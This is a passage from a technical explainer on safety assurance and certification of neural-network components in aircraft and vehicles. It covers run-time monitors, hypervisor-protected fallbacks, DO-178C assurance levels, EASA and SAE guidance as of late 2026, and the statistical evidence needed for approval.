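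The team used a formal specification to generate the software that selects monitors and issues commands, along with a proof that the software is correct. They also verified a model of the architecture, in which each part has a contract stating its assumptions and guarantees.

The team tested the architecture with the network trained only on morning images, and with another trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. In both cases, the monitor intervened by commanding a slowdown or halt, and Cofer reports that the architecture maintained safety despite the defective networks.

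This is good evidence that the design can contain one kind of failure, but only weak evidence about how often the design would fail, because Cofer gives no failure rates. The tests also concentrated on faults in the network, so they provide little evidence about what happens when GPS and the vision monitor are both wrong.

Choosing the boundary is difficult. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu studied a similar network in a flight simulator, varying the aircraft's starting position and heading. Almost no runs succeeded when the aircraft had to stay within 30 feet of the centreline, about half did at 40 feet, and all did at 50 feet. A tight limit would therefore trigger the fallback in runs that would have ended well, while a loose one might let the aircraft leave the runway.

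Waiting before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but lets an aircraft drift further off course. One rule from He and colleagues raises an alarm only if a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for about 10 seconds. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves almost 9 metres sideways in that time. Without a delay, a monitor that checks ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would interrupt the aircraft about every 17 minutes.

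### When the untrusted part is late

A monitor cannot protect the system if other software on the same computer can stop it running. An operating system such as Linux is too complex to verify in practice, and if it crashes, the monitor may crash as well. A learned controller may also produce its command too late.

Mixed-trust computing deals with both problems by dividing each task into an untrusted and a trusted part. The untrusted part runs under an ordinary operating system. That system runs on top of a hypervisor, a small program that controls access to the hardware and is simple enough to verify. The trusted part runs inside the hypervisor, with a timer that the operating system cannot change.

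Two safeguards apply in each cycle. The first checks the proposed action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The hypervisor protects this safeguard's code from alteration, but the safeguard still has to wait for the untrusted controller. The second starts when the timer runs out and issues a default action if no approved one has arrived.

The timer has to leave enough time for the default action. If each cycle lasts 50 milliseconds and the trusted part may need 5 to respond, the timer must run out after 45. The system discards any command that the untrusted part produces later, because the command would be based on old sensor readings.

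de Niz and colleagues tested the design on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, by deliberately crashing the operating system. The trusted parts of both tasks kept running on schedule. However, for a task with a cycle of one second, the first default action came about 1.8 seconds after the last normal one. The normal output had come early in its cycle, and the default came near the end of the next one. Engineers who calculate a recovery boundary have to allow for a gap of almost two cycles.

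They also connected real flight computers to a simulated drone, which normally received a new velocity command every 50 milliseconds. In tests where the untrusted part failed temporarily or permanently, the trusted part commanded the drone to hover, and the drone avoided failure in both kinds of test.

Reserving time for trusted components that rarely run means fewer task sets can meet every deadline. In simulations with ten tasks, the share that could do so began to fall once the tasks needed just over 20 per cent of the processor's time.

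The default action also has to be safe in every enforceable state, because the trusted part issues it without checking which state the system is in. Hovering often meets this condition for a drone. A car on a motorway has no obvious equivalent, since braking hard may be right when the road ahead is blocked but dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

### A minimum value or an independent fallback

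The restricted model and run-time assurance make different demands on engineers.

| | Restricted model | Run-time assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee needed from the LEC | A minimum value, unless later stages can guarantee the whole target | None |
| What the monitor measures | The value of each completed stage | Whether the system can still reach safety |
| Response to a poor output | A stronger implementation later in the chain | A trusted fallback takes control |
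| Usual cost of that response | A longer run | Slower operation or a stop |
| Effect of an overoptimistic monitor | The run may miss its target | The system may switch too late |

In the two-stage example, when the target is 7 or less, B1 is a complete fallback and A2 needs no guarantee, so the chain behaves much like a system with run-time assurance. When the target is 10, A2 needs a guarantee.

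The restricted model is therefore more useful when conventional software can do only part of a job and engineers can prove something about the learned component. Run-time assurance suits jobs that the system can safely abandon. It is easier to apply today because it doesn't require a bound on value, which nobody knows how to obtain for perception.

But the fallback has to be available whenever the monitor triggers it. Stopping can serve as the fallback on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight has to keep moving. Cofer's team planned to study collision avoidance next, with a conventional avoidance function alongside the network. They aimed to guarantee separation only under stated assumptions about how other aircraft behave.

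Run-time assurance also depends on measurement. The taxiing monitors work because they can determine the aircraft's position without the network. If a car's learned detector misses a pedestrian and no other sensor detects her, the monitor will calculate that the car has plenty of room to stop, so the fallback will not take over.

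## What certification would require

Engineers who have bounds, a schedule and a monitor still have to persuade an authority to accept the system. In civil aviation, that authority is usually the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both have decades of experience with conventional software, and much of what they ask for assumes that people designed the software.

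### What certifiers ask of conventional software

Aviation engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as displaying airspeed, and work out what would happen if each one stopped or gave wrong results. The worst outcome determines the software's development assurance level (DAL), from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives the developers have to meet under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, with none for level E.

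| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |

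The rates come from guidance for large aeroplanes and apply to the whole failure, such as the loss of every airspeed display. Engineers can estimate them for parts that wear out, but software fails only when an input triggers a mistake in its design. Under DO-178C, developers therefore show that they took enough care to keep mistakes out, given the harm a failure could cause, rather than claim a failure rate for the program.

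Much of this work concerns requirements, in which developers state what the software must do. At levels A to C, they refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code, and trace each piece of code back to them. They also test how the program responds when something else goes wrong. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions that engineers evaluate.

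The amount of testing rises steeply with the level. Suppose a program raises the spoilers, panels on the wings that help an aircraft slow down, if the pilot has armed them and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. At level C, one test that raises the spoilers may be enough to run every statement. Level B also needs a test in which they stay down. At level A, the developers must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes four tests:

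| Armed | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | up |
| no | yes | no | down |
| yes | no | no | down |
| yes | no | yes | up |

For some objectives, someone other than the developer has to do the checking, because people tend to overlook their own mistakes. This applies to 30 of the objectives at level A but only 2 at level D.

Car makers use a similar scheme under ISO 26262. They rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the driving situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it. These ratings give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. Losing the steering at motorway speed would be rated D, because it could kill someone, motorway driving is common, and the driver could do little about it.

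The National Academies committee describes IEC 61508 as a "horizontal" standard because it applies to a technology across many industries. The standard has four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, a system that operates continuously must have less than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any level above the lowest.

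### What guidance for learned components adds

*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that aviation companies want machine learning for problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. The committee first identified where existing standards fall short and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). The main difficulty, which Cofer described, is that nobody can trace a network's stored numbers to requirements.

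EASA proposed a substitute, learning assurance, in a March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Developers still meet the usual requirements for the system as a whole. For the learned component, they show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the component performs at a specified level, including on new inputs. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list similar evidence in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, a NASA report intended to inform the FAA and the industry's standards.

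Developers first define the operational design domain, the range of conditions the component has to handle. For a network that finds taxiway markings, they might list the sun's height, visibility, rain, speed and surface type. EASA also wants them to record how these conditions depend on one another, since the highest permitted speed may be lower in rain.

The developers can use this list to determine what data to collect. If each of the five conditions has four bands, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and collecting at least 50 images of each would require at least 51,200 images. Counting the images in each combination would have exposed the fault in Cofer's deliberately poor network before training began, because every afternoon combination would have been empty.

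Covering every listed condition would not expose a gap in a condition that nobody listed. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Its developers could have covered every breed, distance and time of day and still missed the problem.

Developers also have to show that the data are accurate. In object detection, people draw a box around each object in the training images and label it. If they leave out a box, the network learns from that image that there was nothing to detect in that spot.

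During training, developers record the network's design and the settings of the training algorithm, and control changes to both as they would for source code. Agogino and colleagues want evidence of performance during training, when training is complete, and after developers convert the model into the form that runs on the aircraft. The last check matters because engineers often round a network's stored numbers to make it faster, and the rounded network can produce different outputs. EASA draws the process as a W instead of the V that engineers use for conventional development, because developers verify the trained model both before and after they implement it.

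Evidence of generalisation connects test results to future inputs. Suppose that a network is wrong on 1 per cent of N = 10,000 independent test images that the developers kept out of training. A standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, then puts its true error rate, with 95 per cent confidence, below

0.01 + √(ln 20 ÷ 2N) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 per cent.

The developers would need about 1.5 million images to shrink the added margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1. The bound also holds only if the aircraft meets the same mix of conditions as in the test set.

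Applicants have to keep collecting evidence after approval. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, suggests asking applicants how they will detect worsening performance, changes in the input data, misuse and unexpected behaviour in service. EASA's 2024 paper also includes objectives for recording data, so that developers can monitor the component's performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

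Monitoring includes checking whether the system is still inside its operating domain. The National Academies committee warns that the detector for this may be a learned component that makes mistakes. Suppose a vehicle may drive only in clear weather, 5 per cent of its trips run into fog, and its fog detector misses 1 case in 50. On 1 trip in 1,000, the vehicle will then drive in undetected fog, where none of the evidence for its other components applies.

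The committee also points out that a system on public roads will encounter things its developers never saw, such as a new type of vehicle. The developers then have to collect more data and retrain the system. Each retrained version needs new evidence because an approval covers one fixed network. Agogino and colleagues describe such an update as replacing one static model with another.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

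The main aviation standard for learned components, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is still a draft. In a 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, their joint committee reported about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The date has since slipped to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's page for the group, *WG-114*. Worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a component improves by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

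EASA is developing guidance and rules in parallel. Applicants can use its concept papers as guidance until rules exist. In June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act without a person present (EASA, 2026). It took comments until 12 August.

The rules began in November 2025 with a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which EASA describes as a set of detailed specifications that respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards these more specific requirements.

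In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. These dates matter less in aviation because most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 amends EU aviation law so that future aviation rules must take the high-risk requirements into account. A company that wants to put a network in a cockpit therefore has to wait for EASA's rules.

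The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It is a plan and contains no requirements for applicants to meet. The FAA intends to rely on industry standards where it can, so the delay to ARP6983 matters in the United States too.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers hazards from faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. If a pedestrian detector misses a pedestrian without malfunctioning, the hazard falls under ISO 21448. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which the organisation uses to publish guidance before it has agreed a full standard.

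### Frozen models and limited harm

Every aviation text here starts with a restricted class of learned components or sets it apart from the rest.

| Text | Learning covered | Highest level for aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324, first issue (SAE International and EUROCAE) | Supervised, with the model frozen | C |
| Concept paper, 2024 (EASA) | Supervised or unsupervised, with the model frozen | C, or D for unsupervised learning |
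| NASA recommendations (Agogino and colleagues) | Supervised, with the model frozen, mainly for feedforward networks | None set |
| FAA roadmap | Separates frozen models from those that keep learning | None set |

In supervised learning, developers can measure how often the model is wrong because the training data include the right answers, which the data for unsupervised learning lack. A feedforward network passes data only from input to output and keeps no memory of earlier inputs.

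EASA says it excludes levels A and B because there is not yet an agreed way to show compliance with some of its most demanding objectives at those levels. It plans to revisit the limit once there is more experience. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) also quotes EASA as calling for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

The draft standard and EASA's concept paper agree on the software levels at which learned components are allowed in aircraft, but not in air traffic control. Air traffic control software has its own levels, and the draft would allow learned components one level higher than EASA would. A supplier could therefore follow the standard and still have a product that EASA's guidance excludes.

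EASA also restricts what the system may do by itself. At Level 1, the system helps a person decide. At Level 2, it can act, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it acts with limited or no human oversight. The 2024 guidance and the 2025 proposal cover only Levels 1 and 2.

Agrawal and colleagues began with a simplified description of a system and set no limit on the harm it could do. The regulators also begin with a restricted case, but they limit the system's harm and autonomy and accept that the description of the network will be incomplete. An unmanned aircraft that uses a network to avoid collisions, with nobody supervising, would be too autonomous for EASA's 2024 guidance. It would probably also exceed level C, because a collision can kill. Yet the 2020 papers' guarantee, which holds in every run, would be most valuable for this kind of system.

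### A runway sign classifier at levels D and C

Level D requires so much less than level C that a learned component may be able to meet existing aviation standards. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021) reviewed these standards and concluded that a low-criticality learned system can meet all the objectives if its developers make certain assumptions about how they train it.

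This is because the objectives for level D mostly concern the software's stated requirements and the behaviour of the finished program. Developers don't have to trace code to low-level requirements or measure structural coverage, the two tasks that are meaningless for a neural network.

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) then extended a worked example from level D to level C in *Runway Sign Classifier*. Their system uses deep learning to detect and classify airport signs. For level C, they used two dissimilar networks instead of one and added data management techniques specific to machine learning.

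Aviation engineers have long used this kind of redundancy. Two independent items developed to level D can together support a level C function, because a single mistake should not affect both. The researchers could therefore avoid the level C objectives that a network cannot meet.

The argument depends on how different the networks' mistakes are. If each misreads 1 sign in 100 and a fifth of those errors come from shared causes, such as glare or a dirty sign, both misread the same sign about once in 500, rather than once in 10,000 as they would if their errors were independent. The ResNet measurements by Abdelzaher and colleagues suggest that shared causes are common when networks process the same image.

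EASA's 2024 guidance could also block this route. It rules out any reduction in assurance level for items within a learned component, at least until there is more experience. If EASA applied this to the sign classifier, each network would have to meet level C by itself, so having a second network would not lower the level required of either.

The classifier was a research example and was not developed for approval. Meeting the objectives shows how carefully the developers worked, but it does not establish how often the classifier is right. This limitation matters less at level D, where an error by definition has only minor effects.

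Real projects have been slower than EASA expected. By 2023 EASA was applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements it writes for a particular product when the general rules don't fit. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) reported that the agency's AI programme manager said its framework would allow a first certification in 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reported another of his forecasts, that in early 2026 EASA might certify a system for detecting other aircraft.

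### How much evidence is enough

The guidance is much clearer about which kinds of evidence to collect than about how much. Agogino and colleagues do not specify what evidence would be sufficient for a given level of criticality, or how engineers should determine that level for a learned component. An applicant could therefore produce every item on their list and still not know whether the FAA would accept the evidence.

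DO-178C determines how much assurance is enough largely by the number of objectives developers must meet. This is less convincing for a neural network, because developers can define the domain, check the labels and control the training, and still get a network that is wrong too often. The joint committee therefore plans a performance-based approach for its standard, with thresholds and an accepted amount of error. Developers would then have to claim failure rates, which they don't have to do for conventional software.

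Engineers may be able to demonstrate such rates for level C. Suppose a network's error could by itself cause a major failure, which is allowed at most once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule for failure-free tests, engineers need about 300,000 flight hours without such a failure to support that rate with 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate those hours in one year. The same fleet would need 100 years for a hazardous failure at level B and 10,000 years for a catastrophic one at level A.

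This is a good argument for the ceiling at level C, although neither EASA nor the joint committee gives it in these terms. It also suggests that experience with level C components will not be enough on its own to justify level A. Ten years of service by that fleet without a failure would support a claim of about one failure per million hours, which is still 1,000 times the catastrophic limit.

The National Academies committee expects engineers to rely on testing for vision, because the available proofs are too limited. It also considers any specification given through data to be incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. Developers have to assume the network behaves sensibly between the examples. On one established test, the best networks correctly classify only about 70 per cent of deliberately altered images.

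### An assurance case for the restricted model

Engineers who built a robot around the two-stage example, with its target value of 10, could present an assurance case to convince a certifier that the robot is safe. The National Academies committee cites UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, as a good example of this approach.

The main claim is that every run within the operating domain is safe. It depends on six others.

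| Claim | Evidence needed | Do accepted means exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler follows the safety rule | Requirements, code review, tests and a check of every stored choice | Yes, at every level |
| Each implementation finishes within c | Timing analysis, with isolation on shared hardware | Yes for simple processors, only partly for graphics processors |
| The model fits the system | Proof that the stages run in order and that each bound holds whatever earlier stages produce | Yes for the order, only partly for the bounds |
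| The monitor never overstates value | A limit on its error throughout the operating domain | For some tasks, such as measuring position |
| Each implementation yields at least v | A proof for every input in the operating domain | For some small controllers, but not for camera perception |
| A total value of V means that the run is safe | A derivation of V from the hazards, confirmed by tests of the whole system | For physical margins, but not for general scores |

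The scheduler is the easiest part to certify because it is the kind of software DO-178C was made for. Its subtraction and table lookup take a few lines of code, and the requirement behind them is exact: the scheduler must never start an implementation that fails the safety check.

The certifier doesn't need to trust the program that calculated the table. A second, much simpler program can check each stored choice with one addition and one comparison. The example has seven choices to check: one for the first stage, and one for each amount from 1 to 6 that the second stage may still have to supply. The longest chain in the ECRTS simulations, with 100 stages and a target of at most 400, has no more than 40,000. A mistake in the optimiser could still make the robot slow, but the checker would find any unsafe choice. EASA's 2026 paper applies the same principle to AI-based tools, which may not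 need approval of their own if someone fully and independently verifies their output.

Testers would concentrate on the values where the choice changes, such as needed values of 3, 4 and 5 at the second stage. These tests would also catch the error if a programmer copied the reversed inequality from the repository version of the ECRTS paper.

The table has no entry for a needed value of 8, because no second-stage implementation can guarantee it. In the model, this case never arises because A2 always yields at least 4. But if that bound is wrong, A2 might yield 2, leaving a needed value of 8, and certifiers ask how software responds to such abnormal conditions. The engineers would have to add a response that the model lacks, such as stopping the robot. They should also record every reading below v, even a harmless one. If A2 yields 3, for example, B1 can still bring the total to 10, but the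 reading shows that the bound, the monitor or both are wrong.

Engineers can support the timing claim with familiar methods. The claim that the model fits the system needs more care, because engineers can see the order of the stages in the code but not how one stage affects another. B1's guarantee of 7 has to hold even when the first stage passes on its worst permissible result.

All six claims have to be true, so a certifier can't be more confident in the whole case than in its weakest claim. If they are 99.99 per cent confident in the scheduler but only 90 per cent confident in A2's bound, a formal proof of the scheduler's code would hardly change their confidence in the whole case, and the engineers would do better to work on the bound.

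The link from the target value to safety is among the hardest to establish because the model defines a run as safe if it reaches V, and someone has to justify that definition from outside the model. For the taxiing aircraft, Asaadi and colleagues connect three claims: the aircraft stays on the runway, its nose wheel stays within a permitted distance of the centreline, and the network estimates that distance accurately enough. All three concern distances, so engineers can derive one from another. If the wheel can safely stray 5 metres and the steering can add an error of 2 metres, the estimate may be wrong by at most 3 metres.

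The engineers could define V in the same way if both stages of their robot contributed to a single physical margin. But a margin for staying in lane doesn't cover a child who runs out from behind a parked car. They would need a target for every hazard they identified, and the original model has only one target. For a detector followed by a planner, they would also need to explain what a total of 10 means when the detector contributed 4 and the planner 6.

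They could instead test the link directly by running the robot many times and checking that every run with a total of 10 or more was safe. But supporting a given failure rate would take as many accident-free runs as testing the complete robot without using the model.
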